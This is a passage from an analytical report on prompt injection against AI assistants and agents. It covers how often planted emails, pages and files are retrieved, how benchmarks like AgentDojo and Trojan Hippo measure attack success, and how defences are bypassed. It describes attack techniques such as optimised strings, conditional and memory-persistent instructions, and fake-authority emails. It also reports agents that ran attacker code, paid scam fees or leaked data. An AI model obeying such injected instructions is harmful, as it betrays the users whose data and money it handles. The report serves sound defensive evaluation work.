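Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested much larger stores. They took 100 questions from each of 11 public collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. For each question, they planted a single text that told the model to answer "Yes" whatever the user asked. The search passed five passages to the model, and the planted text was never one of them.

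The text had nothing to do with any of the questions, which makes this result less surprising. The researchers then added a short string of words to the front, chosen automatically to make the whole text score highly for one known question. With five to ten added tokens (words or pieces of words), the search returned the text almost every time in seven of the collections. Two of the harder collections needed about 15 tokens, and there the search usually returned the text more than 80% of the time. Finding a suitable string cost as little as $0.21 per question.

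The attack was less likely to succeed when the genuine documents answered the question well, while the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang, Bao and colleagues measured how well the documents answered by the similarity score of the fifth-best genuine document. In the largest collection, this score averaged 0.82 for questions where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. A big mailbox is therefore little protection in itself, but a question is harder to attack when many genuine emails answer it well.

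For this to work, the attacker needs to know roughly what the user will ask and which embedding model the search uses. Rewording the question lowered the retrieval rate by less than 10% in most collections. Strings built for one of OpenAI's models still worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested, but strings built for a small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. Aim's researchers faced this problem with Copilot because they didn't know its embedding model.

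### How much of the question does the attacker need?

An attacker can also copy the expected question into the planted text, as Zenity Labs did in 2024. PoisonedRAG, an early and much-cited method for planting false answers in RAG systems, does the same. Chang, Bao and colleagues compared it with their own method, using one planted document and an older Llama model. Both methods produced the attacker's answer 58% of the time, but theirs needed only two added tokens.

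In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied how much of the question the attacker knew. They used two collections of scientific and medical texts and counted how often a planted text reached the top ten results, but did not test whether a model would follow it. For questions with at least eight useful words, an attacker who knew two words chosen at random got a planted text into the top ten 39.5% of the time, rising to 89.5% with four words. These tests used five planted texts per question, which an attacker could deliver as five emails.

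In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) built web-style pages around 300 scientific questions. They used four methods, including filling the title with the question's main terms and adding an instruction to a copy of a relevant article. Between 85% and 94% of the pages reached the top ten search results, depending on the search method. The copied articles ranked there least often, at 59% to 76%.

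| What the attacker plants | Documents in the store | Planted texts per question | Places | How often the model would see it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An instruction unrelated to the question | Up to 8.8 million | 1 | 5 | Never in the tests | Chang, Bao and colleagues |
| The same instruction with an optimised string | Up to 8.8 million | 1 | 5 | Nearly always in most collections | Chang, Bao and colleagues |
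| The whole question, with an instruction | 5,183 | 1 | 10 | 100% | Sung and colleagues |
| The whole question, with an instruction | 3,633 | 1 | 10 | 88.9% | Sung and colleagues |
| Four words of a long question, with an instruction | 5,183 | 5 | 10 | 89.5% | Sung and colleagues |
| Two words of a long question, with an instruction | 5,183 | 5 | 10 | 39.5% | Sung and colleagues |
| A page built around the question | 5,183 | 1 | 10 | 85–94% | Zhou and colleagues |

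The studies seem to disagree about how well copying the question into the planted text works. Sung and colleagues found that it nearly always worked, while Chang, Bao and colleagues report only modest gains, with a retrieval rate of about 20% in one collection. Part of the reason may be that Chang, Bao and colleagues kept the added text to the same short length in each comparison. Questions in that collection average 193 words, so 10 or 15 tokens would cover only a small part of one. Their test also required the planted text to rank in the top five results rather than the top ten.

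All of these rates apply only if the attacker has guessed at least part of the question. A rate of 100% in the table means that the search always returns the text when the user asks the expected question, not that the user will ask it.

### Does a real product make retrieval harder?

Many products split documents into chunks and search them by similarity to the question. They may then use a reranker, a second model that compares the question with each candidate passage more closely and reorders the candidates. An attacker's text can therefore rank high in the first search but lower after reranking.

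Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* that many older attacks, including PoisonedRAG, became much weaker after these steps. When they split planted documents into small chunks, PoisonedRAG's best chunk typically kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question. They estimate that a chunk needs to keep about 70% to survive reranking reliably. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) also reports a large drop when a reranker is added. It describes a simple defence against copied questions, which appends the user's question to every candidate before reranking so that the attacker's text no longer stands out for containing it.

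Both papers then present stronger attacks designed to work despite the extra steps. In Nie and colleagues' attack, every chunk makes sense by itself and is relevant to the question. Aim's handbook email had a similar structure.

Combining keyword search with similarity search also helps against some attacks. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that this blocked every attempt at one kind of attack, which used a pair of documents optimised for similarity search. But Sung and colleagues also used a combined search in their tests with whole and partial questions, and it returned most of the planted texts. This is probably because text that repeats the user's words scores well on both measures, whereas a string optimised only for similarity may contain none of them. Chang, Bao and colleagues did not test their strings against a combined search or a reranker, so their near-perfect rates may be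 too high for products that use either.

A filter can also remove suspicious passages before the model sees them. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a filter reduced exposure from 85–94% to 14–16% while withholding about 0.6% of genuine results. However, the attackers did not adapt to the filter, and the filter had been trained on pages built in the same four ways as those in the test.

### A test with a real mailbox

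The closest experiment to an attack like EchoLeak used the public archive of Enron emails. Chang, Bao and colleagues gave an agent one employee's mailbox, planted one email for each of ten questions and let the agent search. The agent often reworded the question before searching, so planting an email that copied the question was less reliable. When the agent ran on GPT-4o, the search always returned the email with the copied question in four of the five tasks, but only 56% of the time in the other. Emails with an optimised string reached the model for nearly every question.

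Agents that read the email didn't always run the attacker's code. In one setup, a single GPT-4o agent ran it in only 2% to 4% of runs, even though the search returned the optimised email every time. When several GPT-4o agents divided the work, the code ran in 72% to 80% of runs. The researchers think the agent running the code trusted it because it came from another agent in the group.

Zhou and colleagues found an even bigger gap between exposure and compliance. In a follow-up, they tested two small models on 104 planted pages that had all reached the top five results. There was no confirmed case of either model following the instructions, though four cases were too ambiguous to judge. Measuring only retrieval would have greatly overstated the attack's success.

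Chang, Bao and colleagues write that their Enron attack succeeded "with zero user interaction". Each run started with a user's question, so the attack was workflow zero-click. Claude generated the questions from the employee's old mail. They are plausible, but they aren't a record of what anyone asked an assistant.

### From one question to two hundred

Even if a single question is unlikely to retrieve the attacker's email, people ask many questions. If each question has a probability *q* of retrieving it, and the questions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* questions does so is:

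1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each question has a 2% chance of retrieving the injected text, the chance of retrieving it at least once is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup> = 33% over 20 questions and 98% over 200. An attacker who can wait a few months may therefore not need a high retrieval rate.

The formula also shows why "never retrieved" in an experiment is not the same as safe. Zero retrievals in Chang, Bao and colleagues' 1,100 questions would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 0.27%. At that rate, 200 questions would still give the attacker a 42% chance. (The true rate for a text unrelated to any of the questions is probably far lower, but an experiment of this size can't show it.)

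Real questions are not independent, though, because people come back to the same subjects. If an employee's 200 questions are 20 different questions asked ten times each, and the mailbox doesn't change, the search will return much the same passages each time. The chance that the agent reads the injected text at least once would then be close to 33%, not 98%.

People also differ in how likely they are to retrieve the attacker's email. Suppose that one employee in ten works on its subject and has a 20% chance of retrieving it with each question, while the other nine never ask about it. The average is still 2% per question. But if the attacker emails one employee at random, 20 questions give only a 10% chance of retrieval, and 200 give no more, because nine in ten employees never ask about the subject. For a given average, differences between people lower the chance that a randomly chosen person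 is exposed over repeated questions.

The probability can also fall over time, as newer mail pushes the attacker's email out of summaries and down the search rankings. If an employee asks 20 questions a month and the 2% per-question chance halves every month, the total chance levels off at about 55%.

All three corrections favour the defender, but the attacker can influence *q*. An email about a question that the victim asks every month may be read within a month. The attacker can send a new copy when the old one drops in the rankings, write to the people most likely to ask, or cover many subjects at once, as Ravia's team did. If the attacker can share a document with a whole company, differences between employees matter less, because only one of them has to ask.

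The useful number is the share of a particular person's questions that would retrieve a particular text, and none of these experiments measures it. The LLMail-Inject organisers fixed the question for each scenario, the Enron test used questions written by Claude, and the other studies took theirs from collections built to test search engines. The companies that run the assistants could estimate that share from their logs by counting how often people ask about their mail or files and how often those searches return something from an outsider. Without those counts, the 2% in the example is only an illustration. It could be ten times too high for someone who mostly uses an assistant to polish their writing, and far too low for someone who asks for an inbox summary every morning.

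### Agents that browse and agents that write code

A web agent usually has to find the attacker's page and then open it. If the user names the page, the agent will almost certainly read it. If the user asks a general question, the page has to appear in the search results, and the agent has to choose it over the others. An attacker can improve the odds by manipulating search rankings, as dishonest websites have long done, or by planting text in a comment on a popular page.

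A coding agent's exposure depends mainly on where the injected text is. An agent told to fix a particular reported issue will almost certainly read that issue. Many coding agents also load a project's instruction file at the start of every session, so text planted there is exposed each time. But if the text is a comment in one file of a project with 5,000 files, the agent may never open that file. The repeated-question formula is not much use for the issue or the instruction file, where one suitable session is enough. It is more useful for the obscure source file, but an agent's choice of files depends so heavily on the task that assuming sessions are independent is even less realistic than it is for questions about mail.

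Good estimates for these agents would need records of which pages and files they open in ordinary use. The retrieval experiments can't replace those records because they tested fixed collections of documents, not an agent choosing what to open next.

### What is on live web pages?

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) looked for injected text on the public web by searching 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 archive for almost 4,000 known phrases. They checked the matches by hand and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened 1,000 of the searched pages at random would have a 0.8% chance of opening at least one with an injection.

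Agents don't open pages at random, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The search would have missed injections that used unfamiliar wording, were in most other languages, or were shown only to AI agents. But the 9,676 pages belonged to 285 hosts, and injections were rarer on the most popular sites, so an agent that mostly visits well-known sites may encounter fewer of them.

Injected text on a page may also never reach the model, because hiding it from people can hide it from the agent too. Khodayari and colleagues combined their results with those from two other sources, for a total of 15,387 injections. More than half were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. Software that extracts only the page's text would leave these out. Other injections were in comments or metadata, which some agents pass to the model and others discard.

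Most of the injections had little in common with EchoLeak. The most common template was an instruction for AI systems to return random numbers, and many others were meant to stop companies from collecting a site's content or to detect automated visitors. Only 13 of the 15,387 were attempts to steal data, and nine of those were aimed at the system's own instructions. Google, which scanned the same public archive, also found only a small number of attempts at data theft, with little sophistication. It reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google didn't say how common injections were overall, so the rise could be from a very low level.

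These scans cover public pages and leave out most social media. They can't measure how many injected emails are in company mailboxes or how many injected documents people have shared. Those numbers would be more relevant to attacks like EchoLeak and GeminiJack.

Two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler come closer to showing that attackers deliberately try to get agents to read injected text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages. One page imitated the documentation of a Python library, and hidden text told coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key. Documentation was a good choice because a coding agent with an error to fix has good reason to look it up. The other page imitated a cryptocurrency service and told agents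 to treat it as the real one.

Zscaler then sent its own agent to the pages, using 26 different models, and four of them made the payment. The pages could therefore work on an agent that read them. But the agent was in a sandbox and Zscaler chose where it went, so the test doesn't show that any outside agent had found the pages or that anyone had lost money. Even a payment into the attackers' wallet wouldn't prove that an agent had sent it, because the first site also tried to scam human developers.

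Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections found in their study. The models followed the injected instruction in about 1.6% of 5,200 runs. These were controlled tests of a single task, and the models did not have the tools that a full agent has. Some injections may have failed because they never reached the model, since a prompt in a header or comment is lost when software reduces the page to plain text.

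The best evidence that agents read injected text on live websites may already be in the logs of the sites that plant it. Some site owners use injections as traps, telling any AI visitor to contact a certain address. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 such traps on 18 hosts. A visit to one of these addresses would be good evidence that an agent had read the text and followed it, but agents that read the text and ignored it would not be detected this way.

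## What do attack success rates mean when the test guarantees exposure?

Developers and researchers usually measure resistance to prompt injection with an attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. In most tests, researchers arrange for the agent to read the injected text, so a rate of 5% is a conditional attack success rate, the chance that a malicious email succeeds once the agent has read it. The end-to-end rate, which also counts emails that no agent reads, can be much lower. A company could therefore overestimate its risk if it took 5% as the chance that a malicious email sent to an employee will succeed.

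### How AgentDojo chooses where to plant the text

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has become one of the most widely used benchmarks for prompt injection. It gives an agent simulated email, calendar, Slack, travel and banking tools and an ordinary task, such as paying a bill. Pairing its 97 tasks with attackers' goals, such as stealing a security code, produces 629 test cases.

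AgentDojo's simulated data contains placeholders for the attacker's text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that they appear where untrusted content naturally would, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls needed to solve it, and the code that builds an attack puts the attacker's text in the placeholders that appear in those tools' outputs. If the user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May, the agent has to query the calendar, so the text goes into what the calendar tool returns.

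Debenedetti and colleagues wanted AgentDojo's injections to be in places "that are actually queried by the model". This avoids wasting tests on text that no agent would read, but it also gives the attacker a big advantage. AgentDojo's attacker knows the request in advance and knows that the agent must open the data containing the injection to fulfil it, whereas EchoLeak's attacker had to guess what an employee would ask.

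The simulated user gives one instruction and does nothing more, and the tools run without anyone's approval. A program then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as emailing the security code.

Exposure still depends on the agent making the right tool calls, and weak agents often don't. Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, ran four small models on 36 AgentDojo tasks and recorded whether the injected text appeared in the tool messages shown to the model. It appeared in 1,089 of 2,592 runs, or 42%. They used their own software to insert the text, so AgentDojo's usual method might have exposed the models more often. The models were also poor at the tasks, completing between none and seven of the 12 in the office environment without an attack. A frontier model would presumably read the text in a much larger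 share of runs.

These numbers matter because an agent that never opens the email gets the same score as one that reads it and ignores the attacker. The original AgentDojo results show a related problem. Attacks succeeded in only 0.95% of cases against Command R+, an older Cohere model, compared with 47.7% against GPT-4o. But without any attack, Command R+ completed only 25% of the users' tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that weak models often fail to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works on them.

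AgentDojo can also put the attacker's text where it overwrites content the agent needs. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a case where the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced it. The agent then can't pay the bill, even if it resists the attack. This mainly distorts the measure of the agent's usefulness under attack, but it also makes the test less realistic, since a real attacker would want the bill to look normal.

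### How other benchmarks handle exposure

InjecAgent, an earlier benchmark, feeds the model a single piece of hostile data directly, as if a tool had just returned it, according to Debenedetti and colleagues. The model is therefore certain to see the data, even if it would never have called a tool that returned it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) write in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that in benchmarks of this kind, an attack typically counts as successful when the agent makes a tool call that breaks the user's policy.

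WASP tests agents that operate websites through a graphical interface. According to Chang and colleagues, one of its attack templates puts the main instruction in the page's underlying code, where a person looking at the page wouldn't see it. An agent that receives this code could read the instruction, but one that works only from screenshots would miss it, so getting an agent to the right page doesn't guarantee exposure to attacks like this.

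*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that spans many sessions. A simulated user asks an email assistant to read the inbox, which contains the attacker's email. The assistant saves the attacker's instruction in its long-term memory, and the instruction takes effect only when the user later mentions something sensitive.

| Benchmark | Is exposure guaranteed? | What the simulated user does | What counts as success |
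| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InjecAgent | Yes, because the test hands the text to the model | Gives one task | Typically, a tool call the user didn't authorise |
| AgentDojo | Nearly, if the agent is good enough to do the task | Gives one task | The simulated accounts show that the agent met the attacker's goal |
| Trojan Hippo | Yes for the email, but the memory system must save the instruction and return it later | Asks the assistant to read mail, has many harmless sessions, then raises a sensitive topic | The attacker receives all the personal details in the user's message |

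None of the three designs includes a step where the user approves the harmful action. Their success rates therefore apply better to agents that act without approval, like the Copilot Studio agent in AgentFlayer, than to agents that ask before sending an email.

### Converting one rate into the other

The chance that a delivered attack causes harm is the product of three rates:

end-to-end rate = exposure × compliance given exposure × completion given compliance

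Suppose an attacker emails an employee. The employee's assistant has a 30% chance of reading the email and, if it does, a 20% chance of following the attacker's instructions. If it follows them, the data has a 50% chance of getting past the remaining filters and approvals. The end-to-end success rate is then 30% × 20% × 50% = 3%. A test that guaranteed exposure and had no filters or approvals would measure a 20% success rate, almost seven times as high.

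However, 3% per target isn't reassuring if there are many targets. If the attacker emails 100 people and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup> = 95%, and the attacker can expect about three successes. The same model could be much more or less dangerous in other deployments:

| Hypothetical deployment | Exposure | Compliance | Completion | End-to-end rate | At least one success in 100 targets |
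| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent that reads every email on arrival and can send mail freely | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| An assistant that searches mail when asked, with some filters | 30% | 20% | 50% | 3% | 95% |
| The same assistant in a company that rarely uses it | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 39% |

The last column depends heavily on the targets being independent, which is doubtful when they all use the same product. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the vendor has already blocked this attack everywhere, and that it otherwise succeeds against 6% of targets. The average is still 3% per target, but the chance of at least one success among 100 targets falls from 95% to about 50%. The attacker will usually get either no successes or about six.

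Combining the three rates from different studies can also mislead. Suppose half of a company's employees use an assistant that reads every email but follows an attacker's instructions only 5% of the time. The other half use one that reads 10% of emails but follows the instructions 50% of the time. If every attack succeeds once the assistant follows the instructions, the end-to-end rate is 5% in both groups. But the average exposure is 55% and the average compliance rate is 27.5%, which multiply to about 15%. The formula needs the compliance rate among the emails that the assistants read, which is about 9%.

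### Where the test helps the attacker

A test that guarantees exposure overstates how often an attack would succeed per delivered email, and some benchmarks give the attacker other advantages too. AgentDojo's main attack addresses the model and the user by name. In one comparison, it succeeded 47.7% of the time with both names right and 45.8% with no names, but a wrong guess at either name cut the rate to about 23%. An attacker who knew only that a company used some AI assistant would therefore do better not to guess, but a benchmark that always supplied the right names would not measure the effect of a wrong guess.

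Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections near the end of a tool's output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70% against GPT-4o. Attackers can sometimes influence where their text appears, for example if a tool sorts messages by date, but often they can't. Attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, possibly because the attacker controlled a large share of what the tools returned. In a real mailbox search, the attacker's email might be only one of ten results.

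The lack of approval steps also favours the attacker, though probably not by much for users who approve nearly everything. Filters that stop data from leaving can make a much bigger difference because they don't depend on a tired person noticing a problem.

### Where the test is too easy on the model

A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks becomes less informative as developers train their models to resist those attacks. In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, reported in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* that the strongest existing attack on AgentDojo's office tasks succeeded 11% of the time against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model using some of the office tasks and tested them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time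 on the held-out tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments.

That model is now very old, but the gap between fixed and tailored attacks remains. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant, fixed attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time. They then used an automated process that repeatedly revised the attack to make the requested action seem appropriate, for instance by making it appear that someone with authority had approved it. The revised attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time.

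Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also wrote pairs of ordinary-looking business emails that were identical except for one clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user hadn't granted. Two detectors of injected instructions performed close to chance at telling the versions apart. This is unsurprising because the emails contained none of the usual phrases about ignoring earlier instructions, and the detectors were given only the email, not what the user had authorised.

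### What repeated attempts add

Most benchmarks, including AgentDojo, try each attack once. But models can respond differently to the same text, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. CAISI tried attacks with five different goals, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them, 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

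If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts were independent, success within 25 attempts would have been almost certain. But some attacks failed all 25 times, probably because their chance per attempt was much lower than the average.

The same thing happened with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent with the same chance each time, the rate would have passed 99% by the 24th. Treating attempts as independent can therefore greatly exaggerate how much it helps to repeat the same kind of attack. The remaining fifth may still have been vulnerable to an attacker who tried something different.

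In these tests, every attempt exposes the agent to the injection. If an agent reads every email, an attacker can make 25 attempts by sending 25 emails. If an assistant reads only 30% of what the attacker sends, 25 attempts would take about 83 emails on average, and possibly several months. A company could well notice 83 strange emails from the same sender. So the success rate after many attempts is most relevant to unattended agents and to products that an attacker can target through thousands of users.

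### Attacks that wait for a condition

A test can also miss an attack completely because the simulated user never takes the action that triggers it. For example, the planted invoice instruction takes effect only if the user asks the agent to pay. If the simulated user asks only for a summary, the agent should do nothing wrong, and the benchmark will count this as successful resistance. Repeating the test 1,000 times would expose the agent to the instruction each time, but it wouldn't show whether the agent would obey when asked to pay.

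AgentDojo normally gives the agent one task and then resets. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that this leaves out users who give an agent several tasks in a row. They raised this limitation when discussing a defence that lets the agent use only the tools its current task needs. The defence cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, but an injected instruction could get around it by taking effect only during a later task that needed the same tool as the attack.

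Chang and colleagues looked for gaps like this in nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo, WASP, LLMail-Inject and Trojan Hippo. They classified the attacks by nine two-way distinctions, such as visible or hidden and conditional or unconditional. Most of the benchmarks concentrated on attacks that were unconditional, visible to the user, contained in a single text and not meant to change the agent's memory. The less common kinds appeared mainly in benchmarks designed to study them.

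They then checked which categories occurred together. Nine properties make 36 pairs with four possible combinations each, or 144 in total. Of these, 19 (13.2%) appeared in no benchmark. The gaps were concentrated in the 36 combinations made up only of less common categories, 15 of which (41.7%) were missing. A specialised benchmark may test one unusual property, such as a hidden instruction or a condition, but an attacker can use several at once.

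A large benchmark does not necessarily have broad coverage. LLMail-Inject contains a very large number of attacks, but Chang and colleagues could classify them by the contest's four scenarios because each scenario fixed what the attacker wanted and what the user asked.

Chang and colleagues tested the effect of adding some of the missing properties to 40 AgentDojo cases. None of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. The researchers then used another model to rewrite each case so that the attack was conditional, concerned the user's own topic, and changed the content of the agent's actions but not which actions it took. Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded.

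With 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 33%. All three properties also changed together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the condition contributed. An attack that changes a number in a summary may be harder for a model to recognise than one that sends a stranger an email. But a developer who had seen only the original 40 cases would have had no warning of the seven successes.

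Conditional instructions can also defeat some defences that rely on testing. MELON compares the agent's actions when it sees the user's task with its actions when that task is masked. If the agent takes the same suspicious action both times, the injected text is probably responsible. But an instruction that applies only when the user asks for a payment has no effect in the masked run, so there may be no repeated action to detect. In the experiment, eight of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded with MELON, compared with seven with no defence. CaMeL, which separates planning from the reading of untrusted data and enforces rules on tool calls, allowed only one attack, but the agent completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks.

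### How Trojan Hippo tests the delay

Das and colleagues built Trojan Hippo to measure attacks that remain in an assistant's memory and take effect later. After the assistant reads the attacker's email, up to 100 harmless sessions follow. Then the user asks for help with money, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents and includes personal details in the question.

A test that ended after the first session would have found no theft, because the user hadn't yet revealed anything the attacker wanted. After 100 harmless sessions, the attacks succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and 15% to 85% of the time against GPT-5-mini. For Gemini, the rate was about as high after 100 sessions as it was immediately after the assistant read the email.

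Results for any particular user could differ considerably from these averages. When Das and colleagues changed the order of the harmless sessions, the success rate for an assistant that kept past conversations in its context was 100% in 14 of 20 trials and much lower in the other six. What the user discussed, and when, affected whether the attack persisted.

Trojan Hippo also uses strong attacks. A search program rewrote each email for up to 40 rounds, with eight versions per round, using the results to guide later attempts. The program had access to the assistant's standing instructions and to details of its tools and how its memory worked. Das and colleagues then tested the best version on user messages that the search hadn't used. Attackers could run a similar search on their own copy of a public product, though they might not know all these details.

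The benchmark corrects one error of single-session tests, but it still guarantees that the user asks the assistant to read the attacker's email and later discusses a sensitive subject with the same assistant. Suppose 40% of users do the first and half of those do the second. An 85% success rate in the benchmark would then become 40% × 50% × 85% = 17% per delivered email. Most people who use an assistant for years will probably mention money or health at some point, so the 50% figure could be much higher.

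Separating the steps also makes it easier to see what a defence does. Das and colleagues tried limiting each memory to 80 characters to cut short or split up the attacker's instruction. In attacks on Gemini, this reduced the success rate from 85% to 30% for a memory that the assistant searches, but made no difference for a simple list. Another defence let the assistant save and read the instruction but blocked it from sending anything in a session that involved untrusted text. No attack succeeded, but the assistant also couldn't read an email and then reply to it.

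### What do the newest system cards report?

When AI companies release a model, they often publish a system card, a document that describes its tests and risks. The rates in recent cards are much lower than those in the 2025 tests, but they come from different attacks, allow different numbers of attempts and often aren't comparable:

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
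| Claude Opus 5 | General injection test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, with adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
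| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | 2.94% | TechRepublic |

The news site The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 also failed in all 129 browser scenarios. That is an excellent result, especially compared with Opus 4.6, but 129 scenarios can't establish that the success rate is zero. Even if they were a random sample of the attacks that Opus 5 will face, the true rate could be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes the same general point about its own alignment tests: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

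The rate for Claude Fable 5 shows why it matters whether success is measured per scenario or per attempt. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that summarised the model's system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of scenarios ever produced a success, the model is extremely robust. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded, and they were independent, an attacker with 200 attempts at one scenario would have a 56% chance of at least one success. The successes probably clustered in a few scenarios, which would make the second reading less alarming, but the two readings still differ greatly.

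OpenAI's rates seem to be per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes them as the percentage of successful attack attempts across OpenAI's test environments and "not the probability of a production breach". So a rate of 3.77% per attempt is not necessarily worse than Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts, and we can't rank the two models without running the same test on both.

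Other tests of the same OpenAI models gave very different results from OpenAI's own. Trajectory Labs' attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, about five times OpenAI's figure. For GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI reported an average of 2.94%, while Chang and colleagues found 0% on a set of 40 cases and 17.5% after rewriting them. Differences in the attacks and in what the agent could do probably explain most of the variation.

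There is less to compare for Google. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated system that constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses. That was in May 2025, so it doesn't show how often attacks succeed against the current Gemini models. Trojan Hippo's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are more recent, but they concern one demanding type of attack on an assistant the researchers built.

### The case for guaranteeing exposure

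Researchers have good reasons to make sure the agent reads the planted text. A model's developer can influence whether the model obeys a planted instruction, but has little control over who emails its customers or what those customers ask the model to do. One customer may run the model on every incoming email while another uses it only to polish letters, so no single exposure rate would be right for both.

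Guaranteed exposure also makes the test much more efficient. If an agent read the planted text in only 2% of runs, 10,000 runs would show how it responded about 200 times. If it complied 5% of those times, about ten attacks would succeed, too few to compare two models with much confidence. Comparisons would also be unfair, since an agent that searched badly could score better than one that found all the relevant mail.

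Attackers can also increase exposure by covering many subjects or sending more emails, so a developer can't safely rely on the text going unread. An unattended agent that reads everything it receives already has close to 100% exposure. Its conditional rate is therefore nearly the same as its end-to-end rate, if the test uses the same filters and permissions as the real agent.

These are good arguments for measuring the conditional rate, but not for presenting it as the risk to a customer. The conditional rate also depends on the deployment more than it seems to. A model might respond differently to an instruction in a file the user has just asked it to follow than to the same instruction in one of ten search results. If researchers guarantee exposure by putting the instruction somewhere unusual, they may also change how likely the model is to obey it.

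### What a report should state

Shahriyar and colleagues recommend reporting exposure separately from what the agent does, along with whether each altered case is still a fair test of the original task. Chang and colleagues want benchmark authors to list the kinds of attack they include and leave out. To convert a conditional rate into an end-to-end rate, or the reverse, readers would need to know:

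- how many attacks the researchers delivered, how many reached the model's context, and how many of those succeeded, as counts and not only as percentages
- what the simulated user asked, how many messages or sessions followed, and whether the attack's condition was ever met
- whether success means that the model requested the harmful action or that the harm occurred, and which filters and approvals were in place
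- how many attempts each attack had, and whether the rate is a share of attempts or of scenarios
- whether the attacks were fixed or tailored to the model and its defences, and what the attacker knew
- how often the agent completed the same tasks without an attack.

In Shahriyar and colleagues' AgentDojo results, the agent completed both the user's task and the attacker's in 186 of 2,592 hostile runs, or 7.2%. But the agent could obey the attacker's text only if it had read it, which it did in 1,089 runs, so the rate among exposed runs was 17.1%. Someone who saw only the 7.2% might credit the models with resisting attacks they had never read. The attacker's total success rate may be higher than these figures, because the 186 leave out runs where the agent did what the attacker wanted but failed the user's task.

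A company could then replace the test's exposure rate with its own. If its logs showed that its assistant opened 10% of emails from strangers, and the agents in the test were similar to its own, it could multiply 17.1% by 10% and expect about 1.7% of such attacks to succeed. If it later set the assistant to read every email on arrival, the estimate would rise to 17.1%, even though the model hadn't changed.
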